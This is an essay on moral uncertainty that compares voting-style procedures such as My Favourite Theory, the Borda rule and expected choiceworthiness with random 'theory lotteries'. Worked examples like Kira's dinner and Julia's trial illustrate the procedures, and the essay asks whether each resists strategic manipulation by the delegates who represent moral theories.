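# Lotteries among moral theories and whether they resist strategic manipulation

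## Moral uncertainty and the idea of voting among theories

A person is morally uncertain when they do not know which moral theory is correct, which is different from not knowing the empirical facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on malaria would not help her find out. Many of the procedures philosophers have proposed for such cases resemble elections, with moral theories as the voters. Some resemble lotteries, in which the person draws one theory at random and acts on it.

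Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries argued over how probable a moral opinion had to be before a person could safely act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits allowed, for instance, an action whose supporting principle was at least as probable as the principle against it. Analytic philosophers took up the question only in the late 1970s, and most of the literature dates from after 2000, when Ted Lockhart published a book on it.

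Some philosophers deny that there is a problem to solve. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. Harman argues that if moral beliefs counted in this way, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Many who work on the subject reply that nobody can easily find out what the true principles are, so this view does not help Alice decide what to do with her £20.

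### Kira's dinner

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main procedures using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pork pie is best for her own welfare and the curry is worst. She divides all her credence, or the probability she gives to each view, among four moral theories.

Human Welfare is a form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, in which only human welfare matters. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of pigs also matters, but that of clams is negligible. Under Animal Welfare, the welfare of both pigs and clams matters. No Pork is a deontological view, one based on duties and prohibitions, and it forbids eating pork under any circumstances.

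| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

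Under the simplest procedure, called My Favourite Theory, Kira acts on the theory in which she has the most credence. That theory is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, even though she is 60 percent confident that ordering it is wrong.

The result depends on how Kira counts theories. Suppose she learns that Human Welfare comes in two versions, one measuring welfare by pleasure and the other by satisfied desires, and finds them equally plausible, so that each now has 20 percent of her credence. Vertebrate Welfare, at 30 percent, becomes her favourite theory and she orders the linguine, though her opinion of pork has not changed. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the procedure in 2014, tried to settle the count by treating two theories as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this divides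 credence among an absurd number of theories. They imagine someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more. That person would have to follow utilitarianism even where all 98 versions supported the opposite choice.

Kira could avoid the counting problem by asking how likely each dish is to be permissible. This procedure is called My Favourite Option. She adds up the credences along each row of the table and orders the linguine, which is 50 percent likely to be permissible. Splitting Human Welfare in two makes no difference here, since both halves still count towards the pork pie.

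The sum does not reflect how much is at stake. On Human Welfare, the three dishes differ by little more than the pleasure of one meal. On Animal Welfare, two of them involve the slaughter of creatures whose suffering matters. Yet a tick in the table counts the same in either column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general worry that a person following this procedure would accept a 49 percent chance of committing a moral atrocity to avoid a 51 percent chance of doing something just slightly wrong.

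The procedure that does take account of stakes, and the one Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe as the most popular in the literature, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. For each option *A* the person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

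EC(*A*) = P(T₁) × c₁(*A*) + P(T₂) × c₂(*A*) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(*A*)

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who might give the money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. She has 40 percent credence in an impartial theory on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and 60 percent in a family-centred theory on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Weighting each score by her credence in the theory gives the charity an expected choiceworthiness of 400 + 24 = 424 and the family 4 + 36 = 40. She picks the option with the highest total, so she gives the money to the charity, even though the theory she thinks more likely favours her family.

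This procedure is based on the standard treatment of risk. People who are uncertain about the weather or the stock market weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and MacAskill and his co-authors see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. They do not think it matters that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also necessary, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

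The table does not contain enough information to do the sum for Kira. Newberry and Ord think the answer would plausibly be lentil curry, because it is the only dish that neither breaks the prohibition on pork nor requires killing animals that might matter.

Most theories that supply numbers at all do so only in the way a thermometer does, with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Multiplying all of the family-centred theory's scores by 100 gives 4,000 for the charity and 6,000 for the family, which represents that theory exactly as well as 40 and 60 did. But the totals are now 2,800 for the charity and 3,604 for the family, so the family scores higher instead of the charity. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and it arises because nothing in either theory fixes how its unit converts into the other's. Kaczmarek and his co-authors consider it perhaps the most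 important reason for doubting the parallel with ordinary risk, since a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars.

Even with an agreed exchange rate, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine every choice. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. A person with a tiny credence in it might end up organising her life around not stepping on ants. This problem is usually called fanaticism or swamping, and it is hard to remove without also removing the sensitivity to stakes that made the procedure attractive.

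### Theories as voters

Some theories supply no such numbers. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* distinguishes ordinal theories, which only rank options by choiceworthiness, from cardinal theories, which also assign each option a degree of choiceworthiness, so that we can ask how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and his co-authors offer Kant's ethics as a plausible example of an ordinal theory. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it is meaningful to ask which gap is wider. Because a ranking provides no quantities to multiply by probabilities, a person with some credence in Kant's ethics cannot calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness across all her theories.

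Election officials have to pick a winner with similarly little information. A ranked ballot doesn't record how strongly the voter feels, and there is no common unit for comparing one voter's feelings with another's. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, has many rules for this situation, along with theorems about what each rule can and cannot do. MacAskill and his co-authors propose applying these rules to moral theories. Each theory is treated as a voter, its ranking of the options is its ballot, and the person's credence in it is the weight of its vote. Newberry and Ord picture the same arrangement as a parliament of a hundred imagined delegates, each representing one theory. In Kira's parliament, Human Welfare has 40 delegates, Vertebrate Welfare 30, Animal Welfare 10 and No Pork 20.

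The analogy with voting is imperfect because social choice theorists usually assume that all voters supply the same kind of information, whereas one person may simultaneously have credence in an ordinal theory, a cardinal theory and a bare list of prohibitions. Tarsney thinks no single rule suits every combination, and he tentatively favours combining theories in stages as the least bad response.

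For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda rule. An option's Borda score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results across theories, and chooses the option with the highest total.

The case of Julia, a judge, illustrates the Borda rule. She is confident that the defendant is innocent but knows that acquitting him will set off a deadly riot. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options in that order, 34 percent in a version of common-sense morality that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31 percent in a deontological theory that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she convicts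 an innocent man because utilitarianism leads by one percentage point. The Borda totals are −0.60 for convicting, +0.68 for the retrial and −0.08 for acquitting. The retrial wins because no theory ranks it below second, which makes no difference under procedures that count only first places.

The same arithmetic works for Kira's case if we assume some of the rankings. Human Welfare ranks the dishes pork, linguine, curry. Vertebrate Welfare presumably ranks them linguine, curry, pork, and No Pork ranks linguine and curry equally, above pork. Animal Welfare ranks curry first, and we assume it ranks pork last. The totals are then +0.8 for the linguine and −0.4 for each of the others. If Animal Welfare instead ranks linguine last, the gap narrows but linguine still wins. So the Borda rule agrees with My Favourite Option here and rejects the lentil curry. This is to be expected, because the curry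 was attractive due to the strength of the objections to clams and pork, and the Borda rule uses only rankings.

Many voting theorists would instead prefer a Condorcet rule, which always elects an option if it beats every other option in head-to-head contests. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. Julia's retrial is one, beating conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. MacAskill and his co-authors reject these rules because, under any of them, an increase of credence in a theory can make the outcome worse by that theory's own ranking, which never happens under the Borda rule. This problem matters more for credences than for electorates because credences change whenever a person hears a good argument. In their example, a military commander raises her credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and a standard Condorcet rule then switches to an option that this theory ranks lower.

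Its result, however, can depend on how finely the person divides up her options, much as the result of My Favourite Theory depends on how finely she divides up theories. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson withdrew his earlier support for My Favourite Theory after finding cases in which someone who follows it makes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, on every theory she gives any credence to. He finds the same defect in My Favourite Option and the Borda rule.

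Treating moral theories as voters may also introduce the best-known weakness of elections, strategic voting. Under most voting rules, a voter who can guess how others will vote can sometimes get a result she prefers by misstating her preferences. Newberry and Ord point out that My Favourite Option amounts to approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable, and that maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to range voting, in which they score each option. In both cases they stipulate that no one votes strategically. MacAskill and his co-authors think the worry does not arise here, because the person already knows how each theory ranks her options and a theory cannot lie. Their argument is less obviously right when actual people or bargaining delegates speak for the theories. Some philosophers have favoured using chance for other reasons. The article *Doing the best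 one can* argues that a lottery is sometimes the only rational course for a morally uncertain person. If votes among theories can be manipulated, would drawing a theory by lot prevent this, and what would the person give up by leaving the decision to chance?

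## Drawing a theory by lot: the proposals and the moral objections

Instead of counting votes, Kira could fill a hat with a hundred slips of paper, 40 marked Human Welfare, 30 Vertebrate Welfare, 10 Animal Welfare and 20 No Pork. She would then draw one slip and order whatever that theory ranks first. This procedure is a theory lottery. It gives each option a probability equal to her total credence in the theories that rank it first:

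P(*A*) = the sum of P(Tᵢ) over every theory Tᵢ that ranks *A* first

When a theory ranks several options equally at the top, the simplest rule splits its credence evenly among them. In Kira's case, the pork pie gets 40 percent from Human Welfare, the linguine 30 percent from Vertebrate Welfare and the curry 10 percent from Animal Welfare. No Pork ranks the linguine and the curry equally at the top, so its 20 percent adds 10 percentage points to each. Kira therefore has a 40 percent chance of eating the pork pie, 40 percent for the linguine and 20 percent for the curry.

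She has the best chance of acting permissibly if she orders the linguine, which she is 50 percent confident is permissible. If she draws lots, her confidence that she will act permissibly falls to 0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%. No lottery over the three dishes can do better than 50 percent, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Anyone who recommends drawing a theory by lot therefore needs a different reason for it.

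### From random ballots to random theories

The idea comes from the study of elections. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, Zeckhauser (1969) imagined a 101 Club that must pick one form of entertainment for all its members. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. Each group of fans dislikes musical comedy almost as much as the other group's favourite. Yet musical comedy beats either football or ballet by 51 votes to 50, because each group will vote for it to keep out the other's favourite. All but one of the 101 members would prefer an even chance of football or ballet.

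Adding lotteries to the ballot does not solve the club's problem. Zeckhauser showed that whenever a lottery beats the option that would otherwise win, something else beats the lottery. Suppose the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet. Then football beats the even lottery by 51 to 50, the musical beats football by the same margin, and the lottery beats the musical by 100 to 1.

Four years later, in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, Zeckhauser (1973) considered making chance part of the voting rule itself. In what he called the random dictator system, each voter writes down one name, the ballots go into a revolving drum, and the first ballot drawn decides the election. He showed that voters have no reason to vote dishonestly. If there are *m* voters, someone who switches her vote from her favourite, *A*, to another candidate, *B*, moves a probability of 1/*m*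 from *A* to *B* and leaves every other candidate's chances unchanged. Her expected gain is (*v*(*B*) − *v*(*A*))/*m*, where *v* is the value she puts on each result, and this is negative because she prefers *A*. In an ordinary election she might do well to abandon a favourite who has no hope of winning, but in this system her vote always adds 1/*m* to her favourite's chance.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) described the same rule with a hat in place of the drum. He called it unattractive, but he also proved that if voters submit rankings and can never gain by misreporting them, the rule must be much like this one or one other unattractive scheme.

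The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff and the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman had each briefly suggested something similar for deciding political issues. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) developed the idea for legislatures. Citizens would vote in local districts as they do now, but officials would draw one ballot at random in each district to decide the winner. A candidate with 60 percent of the vote would have a 60 percent chance of the seat. Amar wanted to give minorities a fair share of power and relied on the law of averages to do so. In a legislature of one hundred seats, a party with 5 percent support everywhere would have at least a 90 percent chance of winning between two and eight seats, whereas under the existing system it might never win any.

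The version for moral theories appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post there, calls it the sortition model, which one of the post's writers had proposed two years earlier. Under this model, a person with 20 percent credence in Kantianism, 30 percent in virtue ethics and 50 percent in utilitarianism follows each theory in that proportion of cases, choosing by random draw which one to follow in each case. Newberry and Ord separately proposed a moral parliament that votes by lottery, though its delegates bargain before they vote.

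### What a theory lottery avoids

A theory lottery needs only a first choice from each theory, so it works for Kant's ethics, which may supply no numbers, and it never has to convert one theory's units into another's. Multiplying one theory's scores by 100 reversed the lottery winner's choice between the charity and her family, but it does not affect a draw, because that theory's first choice and its share of the slips stay the same.

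For the same reason, a theory cannot dominate decisions by assigning them enormous stakes. Someone with 1 percent credence in the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person will act on that view in about 1 percent of her draws, and would do so even if the view counted an insect's death as a million times worse.

Nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else, creates a different problem for expected choiceworthiness. If a person has even slight credence in nihilism, one term in her sum has no value, and on one understanding this leaves the whole sum undefined. In a lottery, nihilism is only one of many theories she might draw. If she draws it, it rules nothing out, so she can set it aside and draw again.

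Unlike My Favourite Theory, the draw also gives the same result however finely Kira divides up her theories. If she splits Human Welfare in two, each half has 20 slips and favours the pork pie, so the pie's chance stays at 40 percent. If a good argument raises her credence in a theory at the expense of all the others equally, the draw can only become more favourable by that theory's own ranking, a property that Condorcet rules lack.

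### Ties and dominated options

The most basic objection is that a lottery can violate dominance, the principle that a person should choose one option over another if at least one theory ranks it higher and no theory ranks it lower. In the example from *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a person is deciding whether to punch someone. Theory 1 permits both punching and not punching, while every other theory forbids punching. If she draws Theory 1, the lottery permits her to punch, even though no theory ranks punching higher than not punching and all but one rank it lower.

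The post's reply is that she should draw again. Theory 1 ranks the two options equally, so she draws a second theory to choose between them, then a third if they are still tied. This solves the problem completely, provided that she continues until one option is left or every theory has been drawn. Since every theory ranks not punching at least as high as punching, no draw can eliminate not punching and leave punching. The first theory she draws that ranks punching lower eliminates it.

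Drawing again also preserves the incentive to be honest. Gibbard describes a voting rule called a serial dictatorship, in which a fixed dictator picks the winner and, if the dictator likes several options equally, a "prime henchman" picks among them. Neither can gain by lying. A theory lottery with repeated draws is a serial dictatorship in which the dictator and the henchmen are chosen at random. Their reported preferences do not affect the order in which they are chosen, so lying still gains them nothing.

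The second draw changes Kira's odds. If she draws No Pork, she crosses out the pork pie and draws again from the other 80 slips. Of those, 70 belong to Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, which both rank linguine above curry, and 10 belong to Animal Welfare, which ranks curry higher. The 20 percent chance of drawing No Pork, which she previously split evenly between the two dishes, now adds 17.5 percentage points to linguine and 2.5 to curry. Her chances become 40 percent for pork pie, 47.5 percent for linguine and 12.5 percent for curry.

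One reader of the post doubted that a person should always draw again. If delegates can trade votes, a delegate who does not care about today's decision might have traded her vote for support on a decision that matters to her, and drawing again takes that vote away without giving her anything in return. The reader suggested that perhaps only nihilism should lose its turn this way.

### Stakes and missed compromises

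Drawing again does not help when the drawn theory has a preference, however slight. The post changes the punching example to show this:

| Option | Theory 1 | Every other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Punching someone | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Not punching someone | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

With 10 percent credence in Theory 1, the person has a 10 percent chance of punching someone for an improvement of 0.0001 under that theory, even though all her other theories count the punch as a loss of 1,000. The post considers two repairs. She could rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, but some theories may have more at stake in a decision than others. Or she could add a chance of switching to another theory, which would increase with how strongly the other theories favoured a different option. This would complicate the procedure and require her to compare strengths of preference across theories, which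 she was drawing lots to avoid.

A defender of the lottery can reply that if these scores have no common unit, multiplying both of Theory 1's scores by ten million changes nothing of substance. The scores become 2,000 and 1,000, and the gap between them is now as large as the gap between Theory 2's scores. Someone who thinks comparisons between theories are meaningless can therefore dismiss the example. That is harder for someone who thinks rough comparisons are sometimes possible, for instance that the pleasure of one pork pie matters less on Human Welfare than the slaughter of a pig does on Animal Welfare.

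Zeckhauser gives an example that does not involve measuring the voters' values in a common unit. One voter values *A* at 1, *B* at 0.9 and *C* at 0. The other values *A* at 0, *B* at 0.9 and *C* at 1. These numbers describe each voter's own attitude to risk, so each would rather have *B* for certain than any gamble between *A* and *C* with less than a 90 percent chance of her favourite. The random dictator system picks *A* or *C* with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 to each voter. Both would prefer *B*, but it cannot win because neither ranks it first.

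If we replace the two voters with two moral theories, each with 50 percent of a person's credence, the lottery never selects the compromise that is nearly ideal on both. A second draw cannot recover it, because neither theory has a tie for first choice. In the 101 Club, by contrast, almost everyone disliked the compromise, and a lottery was an improvement. Zeckhauser notes that if both voters had valued *B* at only 0.1, the draw between *A* and *C* would have been unobjectionable. But a procedure that uses only first choices cannot distinguish that case from one in which *B* is a good compromise.

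This seems to me the more damaging version of the objection about stakes, but it applies only to theories that can evaluate gambles. A theory that merely ranks options gives no way to tell whether *B* for certain is better than an even chance of *A* or *C*. Newberry and Ord's bargaining before the draw is meant to find compromises like *B*.

### Terrible options with little support

A person who gives 1 percent credence to a theory that recommends something terrible has a 1 percent chance of drawing it. Newberry and Ord accept that a lottery's virtues may seem less compelling once it has selected an option that almost every delegate rejected. If she draws afresh for each of a hundred decisions, the probability of drawing the theory at least once rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

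For a legislature, the same arithmetic is an advantage. Amar calculates that a party with 5 percent of the vote would have less than a 0.6 percent chance of winning none of the hundred seats. A lone extremist could also win a seat, but the other 99 members could outvote him. Amar thought lottery voting workable only for choosing representatives, who would then decide policy together. Kira, by contrast, acts on the theory she draws without any further vote.

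Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends lottery voting for group decisions as well as elections, and so has to deal with extreme minorities directly. He points out that a racist party's policies are objectionable because they are unjust, and would be no less so if a majority voted for them. Courts can strike down such policies before the draw, as they can under majority rule. He adds that many people who vote for extremists do so in protest, expecting them to lose, and might be more careful if any ballot could decide the result.

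Neither reply carries over well to a morally uncertain person. Moral theories do not cast protest votes, and she has no court to consult, because she is unsure what counts as violating someone's rights. She could exclude any option that is wrong according to theories that together have, say, 95 percent of her credence, but this would mean holding a vote before the lottery.

Saunders also suggests a threshold, under which an option would need the support of at least 10 percent of voters to have any chance. Applied to moral theories, this would remove most of the risk, and because it counts support for options, dividing a theory into many versions would not take it below the threshold. But it would also give delegates a reason to lie. Suppose eight delegates out of a hundred favour an option that nobody else supports. In the plain lottery, each of them does best by voting for it. With the threshold,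 those votes are wasted, and the delegates would do better to vote for their second choice if it has enough support to qualify. The lottery is strategy-proof only because every vote, including a vote for a terrible option, counts for the same amount whatever the others do.

### Inconsistency

A person who keeps drawing lots may become difficult to deal with. A friend who made an agreement with her on a Kantian day may find her a utilitarian when she has to carry it out. She may also work against herself. Suppose she has £1,000 and two equally credible theories, one favouring a malaria charity and the other her family. She draws a theory every day for a hundred days and pays a £10 fee to redirect the money each time the result changes. On average, she will switch 49.5 times and spend £495 on fees. A single draw at the start would have been better on both theories, since each cause would still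 have had a 50 percent chance of receiving the money, but without any fees taken out of the £1,000.

Gustafsson found a related defect in My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule, so choosing one of those instead of a lottery would not remove the danger. Saunders makes a similar comparison in the political case. Majority rule can also produce the problem that critics fear from lottery voting, a patchwork of decisions without what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity. For example, a country may be able to afford only two of lower taxes, more school spending and more defence spending, yet have a majority for each of the three.

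These replies show that the lottery is not uniquely bad, but they do not make it easier to cooperate with someone who uses one. In the £1,000 example, the damage comes from drawing again every day, so she could avoid it by using one draw for a whole series of connected decisions. More would then depend on each draw, including the occasional draw of a theory she finds barely credible.

### Is fairness owed to theories?

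People usually defend lotteries as fair, and *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* counts fairness among the merits of the theory lottery. This argument is strong when the claims belong to people. Amar cites *United States v. Holmes*, an 1842 decision about lifeboats in which some passengers must die to save the rest. The court held that, where conditions permit, lots must decide who dies, because only some such method puts "those having equal rights" on an equal footing.

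What fairness requires is less obvious when one group is larger than the other. The philosopher John Taurek considered a rescuer who can save either one person or five others, and proposed tossing a coin so that all six have a 50 percent chance of survival. T. M. Scanlon objected that the additional people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure that gave their presence no weight, and concluded that the rescuer should save the five. A third answer, which Saunders traces to Gregory Kavka, is to hold a lottery weighted by group size, which would give the five a 5/6 chance of being saved and the one a 1/6 chance.

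Saunders favours proportional chances in politics when a minority would otherwise lose every time. He describes a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about economic efficiency and one-quarter are willing to pay for beauty and a clean environment. If the two groups face four decisions, majority rule would give the first group all four. Coin tosses would give the second group two on average, which is more than its share. Drawing a ballot at random for each decision would give it one on average. Saunders thinks this is fair because giving everyone the same chance of casting the decisive vote shows equal respect for each person's agency.

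Under My Favourite Theory, a theory with 10 percent of Kira's credence resembles a permanent minority in that it never determines what she does. But a theory has no agency to respect, and it is no worse off if she ignores it for life. Her 10 percent credence in Animal Welfare also means that she thinks the theory is probably false, whereas the people in Saunders's minority all exist and each has a claim to be heard.

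Fairness might instead be owed to the creatures that a theory would protect. If Animal Welfare is true, the clams have a claim on Kira not to be killed for her dinner, and a small chance that she orders curry does little to satisfy it. If the theory is false because clams do not matter morally, they have no claim at all. Either way, Kira does not owe them a chance that matches her credence in the theory.

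The fairness argument is much stronger when the theories are held by different people. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee has nine utilitarians and one Kantian. If the utilitarians outvote the Kantian at every meeting, she has the sort of complaint that Saunders describes, and drawing one member's ballot at random would answer it. But Saunders recommends lottery voting mainly for conflicts of interest in which no option is objectively terrible, and many ethics committee decisions are not like that. I do not think fairness supports the lottery at all for someone deliberating alone, so the case for it there has to rest on the difficulties it avoids.

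### Runoff and convex randomization

*Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* proposes two modified lotteries that try to use more information than theories' first choices. The first, runoff randomization, has three rounds, and the person draws a theory in each. In the first round, they eliminate the options that are impermissible under the theory drawn. In the second, they eliminate the options towards which the theory drawn is neutral. In the third, they pick the best remaining option according to the theory drawn. If a theory would eliminate every remaining option, they draw another.

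The post adopts this design after rejecting a harsher one in which any theory could veto an option. Under the harsher design, if two theories scored options *C* and *D* at 20 and options *A* and *B* at 1, a third theory could forbid *C* and *D* and so secure *A*, which it only slightly prefers to *B*. With random draws, a theory can veto an option only if it is drawn in the first round.

The runoff makes a person less likely to act on an eccentric theory. Suppose she has 10 percent credence in a theory that recommends punching someone, and all her other theories forbid it. In the plain lottery, she throws the punch 10 percent of the time. In the runoff, that theory must be drawn in the first round, for punching to survive, and again in the third, which happens 1 percent of the time. Theories with little credence therefore get much less than their proportional share. The strength of a theory's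 preference still has no effect, except through where the theory draws the line between the bad and the impermissible.

The runoff also rewards exaggeration. If a delegate who honestly forbids only one option is drawn first, she eliminates only that option, but she could have won outright by declaring everything except her favourite impermissible. If every delegate did this, the first draw would decide the outcome and the procedure would reduce to the plain theory lottery.

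Convex randomization uses the theories' scores and no credences. The person plots each theory as a point, with one coordinate for each option. The post's example has two options, which Theory 1 scores 1 and 6, Theory 2 scores 5 and 4, and Theory 3 scores 1 and 2. She stretches an imaginary rubber band around the three points, which makes a triangle, and picks a point inside it at random. The coordinates of that point are her scores for this decision. In the example she lands on 2 for option *A* and 3 for option *B*, so she chooses *B*.

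If every point in the triangle is equally likely, *A* has a 1/12 chance of winning, compared with 1/3 in a plain lottery with equal credences. Only Theory 2 favours *A*, and by just 1, whereas Theory 1 favours *B* by 5. So convex randomization is sensitive to stakes. It also never selects a dominated option, and adding a near-copy of a theory barely changes the shape.

The method requires all the scores to be on one scale, which brings back the problem of comparing theories. Fanaticism also returns in a milder form, because a theory with astronomical scores stretches the shape so far in its own direction that almost every random point favours its choice. There must also be more theories than options, or the shape has no interior to pick from. The post replies that most theories contain some adjustable quantity, such as how much to discount the future, and so amount to infinitely many theories.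 Leaving out credences seems to me a more serious problem than the post allows, because a theory that the person finds barely credible influences the shape as much as the one she finds most convincing.

To make the person more predictable, the post suggests replacing the random point with the shape's centre of gravity, although this removes chance from the method. Even with the random point, the method does not resist strategic misreporting as the original lottery does. If a delegate for Theory 2 reports a score of 50 for *A* instead of 5, and the others report truthfully, the probability of *A* rises from 8 percent to 88 percent.

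## Who could manipulate a vote among moral theories, and how

Suppose a person divides her credence among three theories that rank options A, B and C differently. T1 has 40 percent of her credence and ranks them A, B, C. T2 has 35 percent and ranks them B, A, C. T3 has 25 percent and ranks them C, A, B. A delegate for each theory submits a ranking, and the person applies the Borda rule. Since there are no ties, she can score more simply than in Julia's case, giving each option one point for every option ranked below it. Weighted by credence, A scores 40 × 2 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 1 = 140, B scores 110 and C scores 50, so A wins.

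T2's delegate prefers B. She already ranks B first, so she cannot give it more points, but she can take points away from A. If she reports B, C, A, then A loses the 35 points she would have given it, and B wins by 110 to 105.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda total if all delegates are honest | 140 | 110 | 50 |
| Borda total if T2's delegate reports B, C, A | 105 | 110 | 85 |
| Chance in the theory lottery, in both cases | 40% | 35% | 25% |

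The same lie changes nothing in the theory lottery, which uses only first choices. T2's delegate could change the odds only by reporting a false first choice, which would move 35 percentage points of probability from B to an option that T2 ranks lower.

Lying can also backfire under the Borda rule. If T1's delegate also tries the same trick and reports A, C, B, then C wins with 125 points, against 105 for A and 70 for B. Yet T1 and T2, which together have 75 percent of the person's credence, both actually rank C last.

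### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Jean-Charles de Borda, who gave the rule its name, knew of this weakness. According to Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, he replied to critics, "My rule is intended for honest men!" A cleverer rule would not have helped him much. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system that makes no use of chance is open to manipulation, and Mark Satterthwaite independently published a proof in 1975. As Gibbard later stated the theorem, any rule that selects a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance has at least one of these features:

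- One voter is a dictator, who always gets her first choice among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two options can ever win.
- Some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking.

Weighting the votes by credence does not prevent manipulation. The person fixes her credences before the delegates vote, so a weighted rule still turns rankings into a winner. My Favourite Theory avoids manipulation because it is a dictatorship. In the example, T1's delegate gets A by voting truthfully, and the person ignores the other ballots. Both My Favourite Theory and the theory lottery are therefore strategy-proof, but only the lottery gives T2 and T3 any influence.

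Procaccia and colleagues prove a restricted version of the theorem for rules that treat all options alike. Their argument is easiest to follow with three delegates and three options.

If a strategy-proof rule selects A, and one delegate then changes her ballot without moving any option from below A to above it, A must still win. Suppose another option X won instead. If her first ballot ranked X above A, a delegate who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the second ballot. Otherwise, both ballots ranked A above X, and a delegate who sincerely held the second ranking would gain by submitting the first. A strategy-proof rule under which every option can win must also reject any option that all the delegates rank below the same other option.

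Now let the delegates' rankings be A, B, C for the first, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third. Whichever option wins is some delegate's first choice. Say it is A, the first delegate's favourite. The proof changes the ballots one at a time:

1. The first delegate switches to A, C, B and the second to C, A, B. Neither has moved anything from below A to above it, so A still wins. All three now rank C above B, so B cannot win.
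2. The second delegate moves A to the bottom and reports C, B, A. Everyone still ranks C above B, so the winner is A or C. If it were C, a delegate who sincerely held the ranking C, A, B could get her favourite by this lie, and the rule would not be strategy-proof. So A wins.
3. The third delegate makes the same change, and A wins for the same reason.

A has now won although two of the three delegates rank it last. Those two cannot rank it any lower, so A wins whenever the first delegate ranks it first. The rule treats all options alike, so the same is true of B and C, and the first delegate is a dictator.

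The problem remains if delegates submit something other than rankings. Gibbard derived his 1973 result from a more general theorem about any arrangement in which the outcome depends on what several people do. He showed that only trivial arrangements guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, which is a way of acting that serves them at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. The theorem covers both the approval marks that correspond to My Favourite Option and the scores that correspond to expected choiceworthiness.

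### When a deterministic vote is safe

With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a delegate can lie only by voting for the option she likes less, which can only help that option. So a person choosing between two options does not need a lottery to keep her delegates honest. The Borda rule and My Favourite Option are also strategy-proof, because with two options both reduce to a majority vote weighted by credence. Expected choiceworthiness can be manipulated even with two options. In the case of the lottery winner, multiplying the family-centred theory's scores by 100 moved the money from the charity to the family, so a delegate for that theory would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

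Another exception covers options that lie along a line, such as tax rates or positions from left to right. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe this as the case of single-peaked preferences, where each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the voters are ordered by their favourites and the middle voter's favourite wins, nobody can gain by lying, and the winner beats every other option head to head.

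The 40/35/25 example fits this pattern if we arrange the options in the order B, A, C. T2 has 35 percent of the credence and favors B, T1 has 40 percent and favors A, and T3 has 25 percent and favors C. The halfway point falls within T1's share, so A wins. T2's delegate cannot make B win. If she names A, A still wins, and if she names C, she gets C, her last choice.

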